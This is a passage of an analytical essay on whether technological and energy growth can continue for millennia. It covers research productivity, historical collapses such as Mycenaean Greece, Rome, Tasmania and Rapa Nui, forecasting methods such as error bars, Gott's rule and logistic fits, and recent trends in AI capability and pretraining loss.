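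### The rising cost of new ideas

Technological progress can also slow because each advance takes more work than the last. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this as research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

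The size of the fall in research productivity depends on how much a fixed number of researchers is expected to achieve. Bloom and colleagues use constant percentage growth as the baseline. If researchers normally add a fixed amount each year instead, their measured productivity falls even when they work as well as ever. But the argument about older civilisations needs percentage growth, so the finding still applies to it.

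Whether the growing difficulty of research defeats the argument depends on how fast it grows. Suppose a civilisation keeps its research effort constant, its power use first doubles in 35 years, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage longer than the last. If the percentage is 10%, the 44 doublings to a star's output take about 23,000 years. At 14%, which is about how much more research each doubling of Moore's law required, they take 80,000 years. At 22% they take a million. If each doubling takes twice as long as the last, only 14 fit into a million years. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy are at least as bad as this last case, since each doubling of overall productivity took several times as much research as the previous one. A growing research force, human or mechanical, would shorten all these times.

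Corbet also cites a 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk as a sign of slowing progress. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later work cites it without citing the sources it built on, which suggests it replaced them. The average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of this decline to faulty records. A paper gets the top score of 1 if the database lists no references for it, and the database is more likely to lack references for older papers. When they removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline survives corrections for missing references. Bloom and colleagues' evidence does not depend on citations, so it supports Corbet's view more strongly.

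### When new technologies take over

Kurzweil's reply about physical limits is that a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. This reply could be extended to all these cases. Flat curves for clock speed or propeller aircraft would then be expected, and only the combined curve across successive technologies would matter.

Growth in computing partly continued after clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and graphics chips with thousands of small processors took over much of the most demanding work. Kurzweil estimated that a thousand dollars bought 10⁸ calculations per second in 2000. A leading graphics chip of 2022 cost $1,600 and performed 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second, or about 5 × 10¹³ per thousand dollars, which implies a doubling about every 14 months. The new chips achieve this growth only on work that programmers can split into many parallel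 parts.

The acceleration that Kurzweil predicted did not happen. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023, but the graphics chip falls short of that by a factor of about 400. Corbet also notes that growth in the speed of the world's top 500 supercomputers has flattened. New technologies have kept computing growing exponentially, but not at the double-exponential rate Kurzweil used to reach his figure of 10⁶⁹.

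Until about 1970, faster forms of transport kept replacing slower ones. Railways took over from horses, aircraft from railways, and jets from propellers. The next technologies, Concorde and the Moon rockets, arrived on time and worked, but they did not take over because too few people would pay for them. Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the one before, while the cost of going faster rises. A flight of 5,600 km takes 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, and doubling it again saves only 1.6.

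Kurzweil's rule holds only if a successor technology works and customers want what it offers. Computing has met both conditions, because people keep finding new uses for cheaper calculation. Power use could grow to a star's output only if there were customers for each of the 44 doublings.

### Which causes would apply elsewhere

| Trend | Main cause of the slowdown | Would it apply to any civilisation? |
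|---|---|---|
| World population | Deliberate choice | Only to species with similar motives |
| Energy use | Rising cost and satisfied demand | Costs perhaps, demand not necessarily |
| Airliner speed | Rising cost, due to air resistance | To any that travels through an atmosphere |
| Human spaceflight | Deliberate choice | No |
| Clock speed | Physical limit | To any that uses similar chips |
| Research productivity | Rising cost | Probably, if easy discoveries come first everywhere |

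The one clear physical limit in the table slowed growth the least, because engineers found a way around it. Choice and satisfied demand slowed growth much more, though a different species might choose differently or want more. These cases are therefore good evidence against the claim that a typical civilisation grows until it reaches the limits of physics, but weaker evidence against the claim that at least one does.

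Fertility has fallen in societies with very different religions, governments and incomes, so modern life might have this effect on any species that industrialises. If it does, falling fertility would be a common cause of slower growth across civilisations. But the 236 countries share one biology and trade and communicate with one another, so they are far from 236 independent cases.

A population that shrinks because most people choose to have few children can also start growing again. If 0.1% of a population grows by 2% a year while the rest shrinks by 0.5%, the minority becomes the majority in about 280 years. This requires the minority's descendants to keep having large families for about ten generations, but in most societies on record, many children of large families have had small ones.

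## Collapse and the loss of technology

Technological growth can also reverse. Several societies have lost abilities that their ancestors had, sometimes for centuries. A civilisation that lost abilities and never recovered them would violate premise 3 more severely than one whose growth only slowed. An observer at the height of one of those earlier societies would have had about as much reason to expect growth to continue as Dyson and Kardashev did.

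### Writing in the Aegean

From about 1400 BC, palaces such as those at Mycenae and Pylos controlled much of mainland Greece. Their officials kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B, which recorded an early form of Greek. Their builders put up the Treasury of Atreus, a tomb with a dome 14.5 metres across, which remained the widest in the world for over a thousand years. By 1250 BC the palaces had been growing for a century and a half, and someone at Pylos would have expected them to go on growing.

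Around 1200 BC fires destroyed most of the palaces, and Linear B disappeared with them. The next securely dated writing in Greece comes from the eighth century BC, more than 400 years later, and uses an alphabet the Greeks adapted from the Phoenicians.

The loss of writing in Greece was limited. Only a few dozen people at each palace wrote Linear B, judging by the handwriting, and they used it almost entirely for lists of goods, land and workers. Once the palaces were gone, nobody needed scribes to keep their accounts. Greek speakers on Cyprus went on writing in a local script, and ironworking spread through Greece during the centuries without writing. The new alphabet was also much easier to learn, with about two dozen letters in place of nearly 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods.

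Scholars still disagree about what destroyed the palaces (raiders, drought, earthquakes and revolt all have supporters) and about how far the population fell. Some also think the Greeks borrowed the alphabet well before the oldest surviving inscriptions and wrote on materials that have since rotted, which would shorten the gap in writing.

### Lead and shipwrecks in the Roman West

Roman smelters got silver from lead ore by heating it to about 1,200 °C, and wind carried some of the lead fumes to Greenland, where snow buried them. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) took about 12 lead measurements from an ice core for each year of the Roman period. They dated the layers to within a year or two and used a model of the winds to estimate how much lead Europe had emitted.

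Emissions under the early Empire were nearly four times those of the late Republic, when wars in Spain had disrupted the mines. An observer in 160 CE who fitted an exponential to the low point of about 70 BCE and the current level would have found growth of 0.6% a year and projected another 35-fold rise by 750. Instead, a plague, probably smallpox, broke out in 165, and emissions plunged. They reached their lowest level in the third century, during civil wars and a second plague, and the first major recovery came only in about 750.

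McConnell and colleagues interpret the record as evidence of sustained economic growth until the plague. Their dates suggest a jump followed by a high plateau, because emissions rose quickly after 17 BCE and the highest peak was over by 9 CE, when Rome lost its mines east of the Rhine. Emissions estimated from the ice are also uncertain by a factor of two. Lead from northern Spain and Germany reached Greenland two to five times more readily than lead from the southern Spanish mines, so moving production north would have raised the amount of lead in the ice even if output stayed the same.

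Lead is also a narrow measure of an economy. It follows silver mining, and by the end of the third century Rome had largely stopped making silver coins. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* notes that people sometimes recycled old metal instead of smelting new ore, which could hide continued metalworking. Peat bogs show a similar pattern to the ice, however. An index of lead pollution in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* falls from about 63 in the late Roman period to 42 in 500–1000 CE, then rises to 91 and later 130 during the rest of the Middle Ages.

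Shipwrecks show an earlier peak. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists over 1,200 ancient wrecks, mostly in the Mediterranean, and their number peaks around the first centuries BCE and CE, then falls steeply. But divers usually find a wreck by its heap of clay jars. Andrew Wilson, one of McConnell's co-authors, has pointed out that merchants began shipping more wine in wooden barrels, which rot, so later wrecks are harder to find. Divers have also explored the coasts of France, Italy and Spain far more than those of North Africa. Safer ships would lower the count too. The wrecks are therefore evidence of a decline in trade but a poor guide to its size or date.

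It is clearer which abilities the West lost than how large its economy was. Builders there stopped making large concrete structures, and nobody built a wider dome than that of the Pantheon in Rome (43 metres, finished in about 126) until the fifteenth century. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that in Britain, where even the potter's wheel went out of use for a time, living standards fell below those of the centuries before the Roman conquest. Other historians, following Peter Brown, see the period as a gradual transformation in which Roman law, the Church and much learning survived. Both views can be right, because crafts can decline while law and learning continue. The eastern half of the Empire lasted until 1453, and in the sixth century its builders gave Hagia Sophia in Constantinople a dome about 31 metres wide.

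### Iron in Song China

Robert Hartwell estimated in the 1960s that China's iron output rose from 13,500 tons in 806 to 32,500 in 998 and 125,000 in 1078, under the Song dynasty. The last figure is not far short of what all Europe made in 1700. Growth averaged 0.8% a year over the whole period and 1.7% over its last 80 years, so an observer in 1078 would have seen growth speeding up. If growth had continued at the slower rate, China would have made 20 million tons in 1700. At the faster rate, it would have made over 4 billion, more than the whole world makes today.

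Hartwell tied the boom to demand from the capital, Kaifeng, which invaders captured in 1127. Output in the north fell during the wars and floods that followed. Chinese ironworkers still knew how to run blast furnaces and smelt with mineral fuel, so this was much more a loss of output than of technology.

The size of the boom is also in doubt. The historian Donald Wagner objected that the surviving figures are tax receipts and quotas, which record what the government collected, not what ironworkers made. Hartwell had to assume a tax rate to estimate output, so a change in tax collection would look the same in his series as a change in output. Wagner accepted that the industry grew greatly. But nobody can say with confidence how fast it grew, how far it fell or when it passed its old peak, so Hartwell's figures are weak evidence for any argument about growth or collapse.

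### Tasmania and the number of people who can learn

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while people 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), attributes the difference to how few people Tasmanians could learn from. He also cites evidence that they lost technology they once had. At one site there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and by 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago.

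The model follows the average skill z̄ of a population with N learners.

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
2. Copies are usually worse than the original. The most likely result is worse by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners end up better than their teacher through luck or experiment.
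4. The best of N people is further above the average the larger N is, by β ln N for the distribution that Henrich uses.

Putting these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant, about 0.577. Skill rises if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε) and falls if N is smaller. Henrich illustrates this with a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000, and estimates that Tasmania had about 800 at the time of European contact.

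| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | With 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | improves | improves |
| 6 | 227 | improves | improves |
| 8 | 1,670 | improves | declines |
| 10 | 12,400 | declines | declines |

A smaller population can therefore keep improving its simple tools while losing its complicated ones. This fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer during the same millennia.

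Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the archaeology and the mechanism. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, yet Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. The model predicts that the harder skills would be lost first. Henrich had himself acknowledged that the fish bones used as evidence of fishing may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. He replied that Tasmanians would then never have developed fishing, which is just as puzzling when compared with their neighbours. That reply defends the comparison with Australia, but if Tasmanians never fished, their not fishing is not evidence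 that they lost a skill.

The critics also say that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case population size matters little. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other causes of complex toolkits, six found that population size had no effect, and several of these found that environmental risk mattered instead.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that the tests used census counts of single groups, when the model concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. They also cite experiments in which the size of a group affected how much skill it built up. On learning from parents, they point to Henrich's original equation for a population in which learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time. This is the same formula multiplied by p, so skill changes more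 slowly but the number of learners needed is the same.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because the equation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they copied their parents as imperfectly as they copy experts, a population would need more learners to keep a skill. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still describes the link with population size as highly debated, with findings on both sides. Tasmania is therefore a plausible but unproven example of loss through isolation.

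The formula is mildly reassuring for a large civilisation, because N enters only through its logarithm. Eight billion learners could sustain a skill with a difficulty of 23.4. If 99.9% of them died, the survivors could still sustain a skill with a difficulty of 16.5, provided they stayed in contact. For the same reason, the slow fall in population that demographers now expect would have little effect through this mechanism.

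### Rapa Nui

For decades Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, was the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In this account, the islanders cut down their trees to support about 15,000 people and the carving of giant statues. Famine and war followed in the 1600s and killed most of the islanders. European visitors in the 1700s estimated 1,500 to 3,000 inhabitants, who in this account were the surviving 10–20%.

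Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this with DNA. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because everyone descends from the few survivors. The team sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum and who were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s. They then simulated genomes under many possible population histories and compared them with the real ones. The best match was a small founding population that grew slowly, by less than 0.3% a year, with no later crash. Histories in which half the population or more died in the 1600s did not fit.

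The method shows how the population changed over time, not how many people there were, and it does not rule out a milder decline. But the islanders' real catastrophe came from outside in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of them. A later smallpox outbreak left about 110 alive.

Rapa Nui did lose its forest, probably through rats as well as people. Without large trees the islanders could not replace their ocean-going canoes, and they gave up the long voyages that had brought them there. They therefore lost an important technology, although their population did not crash. The popular belief in a crash was based mainly on the damaged landscape, the abandoned statues and a guess at the earlier population. The evidence for other textbook collapses is similarly indirect, and people chose them as examples because they were dramatic, so we can learn little from a list of them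 about how often societies collapse.

### How long states last

Historians have much better dates for the ends of states than for losses of technology. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues studied how long states last using the method researchers use to study death rates in ageing people. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that their data covered 324 premodern states over five millennia. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years throughout adult life, but a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries and then stays roughly constant, so a few states last for thousands of years. Scheffer and colleagues suspect that states weaken over those first 200 years, so that a drought or an invasion that a young state would survive ends an old one.

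Some writers have used figures like these to estimate how long technological civilisations last. In 2002 Michael Shermer averaged the lifetimes of 60 historical civilisations, got about 420 years, and used that in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out signals. If 420 years were the limit, the extrapolation would fail, because growth of 2% a year for that long multiplies power by about 4,000, while reaching the Sun's output takes a factor of 2 × 10¹³.

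But a state can end without its people losing any technology. Conquerors usually want working mines, farms and workshops, and a coup changes only the people in charge. Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia lasted at most around 300 years, according to Washington State University, and ironworkers went on casting iron through all of them. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites comparative research in which traits tied to the external environment, such as technology, changed more slowly than traits tied to social structure. Technology also advanced a great deal over the 5,000 years covered by the data, which could not have happened if each of the 324 fallen states had taken its technology with it.

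The exceptions are abilities that only a state will pay for. Linear B disappeared when the palaces fell, and Roman silver mining shrank with the imperial economy. Building structures to capture a star's light might well be another such ability. If so, a civilisation could abandon the project after a change of government, even if it kept all its knowledge.

### One world civilisation

In every case so far, other people kept the lost knowledge or developed something better. The Greeks took their alphabet from the Phoenicians. Western Europeans recovered much of Greek science from Arabic translations and from Constantinople. Historical collapses were regional, so they cannot show what would happen if a planet-wide civilisation collapsed, which is what matters for premise 3.

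Tasmania is the closest parallel to a planet, because it had no neighbours to learn from. If Tasmanians ever fished, they stopped and did not start again in nearly 4,000 years, while people on the Australian side of the strait never stopped. A planet is isolated in the same way unless another civilisation is in touch with it.

A connected world may be safer because copies of most written knowledge now exist on every continent and undamaged regions can help damaged ones. West Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 but had passed their pre-war output per person by about the mid-1950s, helped by food, loans and machinery from abroad. Contact also protects skills in the models. In the simulations of *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, camps kept their useful skills through bad periods as long as they adopted skills from distant groups at least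 as fast as they lost them.

The opposing case is that connections can also spread harm. The plague of 165 travelled through an empire joined by roads and shipping, and Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months. Nuclear weapons could damage all the major industrial regions in a single war. Specialisation adds another risk. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing a population into specialised guilds may let it develop a more complex culture but make losses more likely. In Henrich's formula, N for a specialised skill is the number of people learning it, which may be a few thousand in a world of eight billion. Written instructions and automatic machines make skills easier to pass on, but many industrial processes still depend on experience that nobody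 has written down.

The two arguments concern different risks. If a world has ten separate regions, each with an independent 10% chance of losing some technology in a given millennium, the chance that all ten lose it in the same millennium is one in ten billion. Adding a 1% chance of a disaster that strikes all ten at once raises the total risk to about 1%, so the shared disaster accounts for almost all of it. Connecting the regions makes it easier to replace what one of them loses, but it can also make a shared disaster more likely. The second effect matters more for a civilisation that already has many copies of its knowledge. Such a civilisation, if connected, is therefore probably safer from the kinds of collapse found in the historical record, but more exposed to a collapse of every region at once, which has no historical precedent.

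The record is too short to determine how large that second risk is. Industry has existed for less than 270 years, without a global collapse. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of lasting this long would be about 7%, so a risk that high is unlikely. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 76%, which is consistent with our history. Yet at 0.1% a year, a civilisation would have only a 21% chance of avoiding collapse for the 1,550 years it would take to reach a star's output at 2% growth. Our 270 years without collapse are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would be here to observe the record if a collapse had killed everyone.

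## How forecasters estimate the chance that a trend will flatten

The argument about older civilisations depends on the probability that growth lasts until it reaches the projected level, and 270 years of industry are too short a record to estimate that probability. Forecasters of costs, energy use and computing face the same problem over shorter periods. They base their estimates on the size of past forecasting errors, the age of a trend, the shape of its curve, imagined future scenarios, or the factors that growth depends on.

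### Error bars that widen with time

The simplest method is to extend the past growth rate and calculate the likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived this error for a quantity that grows by a steady percentage on average, with a random shock each year.

1. Take the logarithm of the quantity, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by the average growth rate plus a random shock of typical size s.
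2. Future shocks add up. Over t years they contribute s²t to the variance, the square of the standard deviation.
3. The forecaster estimates the average growth rate from m years of data, and this estimate is typically wrong by s/√m. Over t years the mistake builds up to ts/√m, which adds s²t²/m to the variance.
4. The total variance is s²(t + t²/m).

Suppose a forecaster has 60 years of energy data with yearly shocks of 2%. The standard deviation of the projection's logarithm is 0.02 × √(t + t²/m), where t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. Ten years ahead, it is 0.068, so the projection is uncertain by about 7%. At 3,000 years, it is 7.8, so the projection is uncertain by a factor of e⁷·⁸, or about 2,500, in either direction, even if the trend never breaks. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small error in the estimated growth rate.

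Farmer and Lafond tested the method on the past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly took six years of data, projected the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projection with the actual cost. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. Allowing for this raises the uncertainty at 3,000 years from a factor of 2,500 to a factor of about 46,000. Beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than projected, although the data at that range are limited.

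The test was easier than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

Even these very wide error bars only slightly weaken the argument about older civilisations. Growth of 2% a year for 3,000 years multiplies energy use by 6 × 10²⁵, and matching the Sun's output takes a factor of only 2 × 10¹³. With the larger uncertainty, the chance of falling short is still below 1%.

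That confidence comes from the method's main weakness, its assumption that the growth rate is an unknown constant. After 60 years of growth near 2%, a constant rate of zero is almost impossible, but the formula can't represent growth that lasted 60 years and then stopped. Farmer and Lafond found that the sudden changes of trend in their data were too small and too rare to spoil their forecasts. But they looked no more than 20 years ahead, and premise 3 concerns a period at least 75 times as long.

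### Estimates from the age of a trend

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in *Nature* in 1993 that we can estimate how much longer something will last from its age alone.

1. Suppose a trend lasts L years in total and has lasted T years so far. If we are observing it at a random moment, the fraction that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1.
2. The trend will last more than t further years if L is greater than T + t, which means that the fraction passed is less than T/(T + t).
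3. The probability of that is T/(T + t).

Gott had tried the reasoning on the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969 when it was eight years old. It gave a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and the Wall fell 20 years later. One success on a forecast with a 50% chance of being right is weak evidence for the reasoning.

The formula is easy to apply to growth. The table gives the chance that growth will last 1,550 years, the time that energy use growing at 2% a year would take to match the Sun's output, and the chance that it will last 3,000 years, roughly the time that Dyson and Kardashev allowed.

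| What has lasted | Age in years | Chance of 1,550 more | Chance of 3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth since about 1950 | 75 | 5% | 2% |
| Industrial growth | 200 | 11% | 6% |
| Growth since the start of farming | 10,000 | 87% | 77% |
| Our species | 300,000 | 99.5% | 99% |

Every row uses the formula correctly, but the answer ranges from 2% to 99% depending on which trend the forecaster decides humanity's growth belongs to. This is the reference-class problem, and Gott's method has no rule for solving it.

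The estimates are closer if we ask whether growth will reach a given level instead of whether it will last a given number of years. The trend that has lasted since the start of farming is mostly very slow growth. At 0.05% a year, the rate that von Hoerner's population figures imply for 2,000 years ago, energy use would take about 61,000 years to match the Sun's output. A 10,000-year-old trend has a 14% chance of lasting that much longer, close to the 11% for two centuries of industrial growth. The 77% figure was high only because it combined the long history of slow growth with the short time that fast growth would need to reach the same level.

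Both figures still depend on the assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. People write about a trend when it is new or spectacular, so forecasters probably see many trends earlier than Gott's reasoning assumes, and his formula would then underestimate how long they last. The formula also leaves out what we know about why growth happens, so it would give the same odds to a fashion and an industry of the same age.

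### Comparing exponential and logistic curves

A forecaster can also fit a curve that flattens and one that doesn't, and see which matches the record better. The main obstacle is that a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Forecasters can also infer a ceiling that doesn't exist, as recent work on AI illustrates.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's work, puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

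Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading systems in METR's data. Its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the logistic curve for two reasons, neither of which is evidence that growth will slow. It has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted the logarithms. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total squared error, while putting a 4-minute horizon at 8 minutes adds only 16, so the score depends mostly on a few recent systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested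 the curves only on the data used to fit them. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of it are.

The single logistic curve failed quickly. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so this one allowed at most one more doubling after June 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that newly tested systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. They estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown by a factor of 3.4 to 4 from June 2025 to February 2026.

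Ge and colleagues also had a more careful model, in which ability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The fitted inflection points were in November 2024 and June 2026. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened soon afterwards. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure, so the plateau has not appeared when the model predicted.

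The model explains well how separate S-curves can look like one exponential. In a simplified version, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last. This is a mathematical version of Kurzweil's point about new technologies taking over, except that the number of technologies is fixed. The forecast therefore depends on whether another technology arrives, which Ge and colleagues say cannot be determined from their data. This dependence also makes the forecast hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any further growth to a breakthrough.

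A fairer way to compare curves is to hold back some of the data and test how well each curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, because of reasoning models. This method guards against curves with too many parameters, but it cannot reveal a distant ceiling, because the held-back data come from the same few years as the rest.

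A careful fit to METR's record up to late 2025 placed an inflection point where there was none, even though the record covered about a dozen doublings. The sixty years of world energy data cover barely two doublings.

### Sets of scenarios

Scenario builders describe several futures that seem possible and ask what each would be like, rather than fitting curves. Haqq-Misra and colleagues built ten scenarios for the Earth in a thousand years. They started with combinations of political, economic, social and technological conditions and removed those that contradicted themselves. They then worked out from people's needs in each remaining world what its technology would look like from a distance.

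Four of the ten worlds in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* are still growing. Three have stopped growing and are stable, two have collapsed to a stable state, and one alternates between growth and collapse. The paper's energy figures can be compared with present trends.

| Scenario | Energy use compared with today | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 times | −0.30% |
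| Restoration | 0.5 times | −0.07% |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | 0.03% |
| Ouroboros | 3.3 times | 0.12% |
| Big Brother is Watching | 3.3 times | 0.12% |
| Out of Eden | 3.3 times | 0.12% |
| Transhumanism | 5 times | 0.16% |
| Wild West | 13 times | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 times | 0.98% |

Eight of the worlds use more energy than we do, but only four are still growing, because a civilisation can expand for centuries and then stop. None of them sustains today's growth of 2% a year, and even Deus Ex Machina averages slightly less than the 1% a year that Kardashev assumed.

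Six of the ten futures lack continued growth, but this does not mean that growth has a 60% chance of ending. The count depends on which futures the team could imagine and found consistent, and on how it divided them. If the team had split Deus Ex Machina into two versions, one with contented citizens and one without, five of eleven worlds would be growing, without any change in the real future. Forecasters can use a scenario set to remind themselves that growth might end in several quite different ways, some of them pleasant, but they have to get the odds from another source.

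### Inputs and bottlenecks

Growth in one quantity depends on growth in others, and some of those have limits that are easier to see than the limit on the trend itself. A forecaster can list these inputs, estimate how long each can keep growing, and expect the trend to slow when the first one stops.

Suppose the largest AI training run costs $10 billion and the cost triples every year. The world's economic output is about $120 trillion a year. The largest run would cost 1% of that after 4.4 years and all of it after 8.5, so growth in spending has to slow within a decade. A curve fitted only to past spending would not show this limit. The forecaster still doesn't know whether AI ability will flatten too, because cheaper chips or better training methods could make up for the slower growth in spending.

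The main weakness of studying bottlenecks is that it can lead forecasters to expect growth to stop too soon, because an obstacle is usually visible before the way round it is. Forecasts of solar power are the best-known example. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024 it had about 2,000 gigawatts, so capacity had grown by roughly 35% a year, compared with the 12% in the projection.

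In one annual outlook after another, the agency showed the number of new panels installed per year rising until publication and then staying roughly level, while real installations kept climbing. The agency has explained that these were scenarios based on government policies at the time, not forecasts. That is accurate, but many people used the figures as forecasts, and when growth depends on new policy, assuming fixed policies amounts to assuming that growth will flatten.

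The projections also underestimated a feedback loop in which more production made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels attracted more buyers and more generous policies. Extrapolating the price trend was more accurate here than analysing the industry in detail. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, a 2,330-fold drop after inflation. In 2015 they projected that it would keep falling by about 10% a year, with only a 5% chance that panels would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013. Their central projection for 2024 was 27 cents, and buyers that year paid between about 10 and 30 cents, depending on the country.

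Detailed analysis can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. So we can't conclude from solar power that experts always expect growth to end too early.

More information about inputs doesn't automatically improve a forecast either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared predicting costs from the date alone with predicting them from the total number of units produced so far, a measure of experience. The production data gave only slightly better forecasts. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, presumably because production had grown steadily and so gave much the same information as the date.

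### A bend in the AI trend

Forecasters of AI currently have to judge whether a trend has accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines that meet in February 2026 fit the data well. Before that date loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after it by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

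The faster line rests on only about nine months of data. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem early in 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten again once the backlog is gone.

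The loss fell by about 0.2 over four years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast one, an average of roughly 0.043 a year. If all the progress since February is catching up, that average is a better guide to the future than either trend line. It is twice the old rate but little more than a quarter of the new one.

Two broader indexes of AI ability show no break where the loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text much better need not score much better overall.

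Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and lists this among the measure's limits, although loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of the later training.

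A language model's loss must eventually stop falling, because some parts of any text are unpredictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown position of this floor among the difficulties of using loss to limit AI development. So loss could level off while ability kept growing. Energy use, as a measure of what a civilisation can do, could also level off while the civilisation's abilities kept growing.

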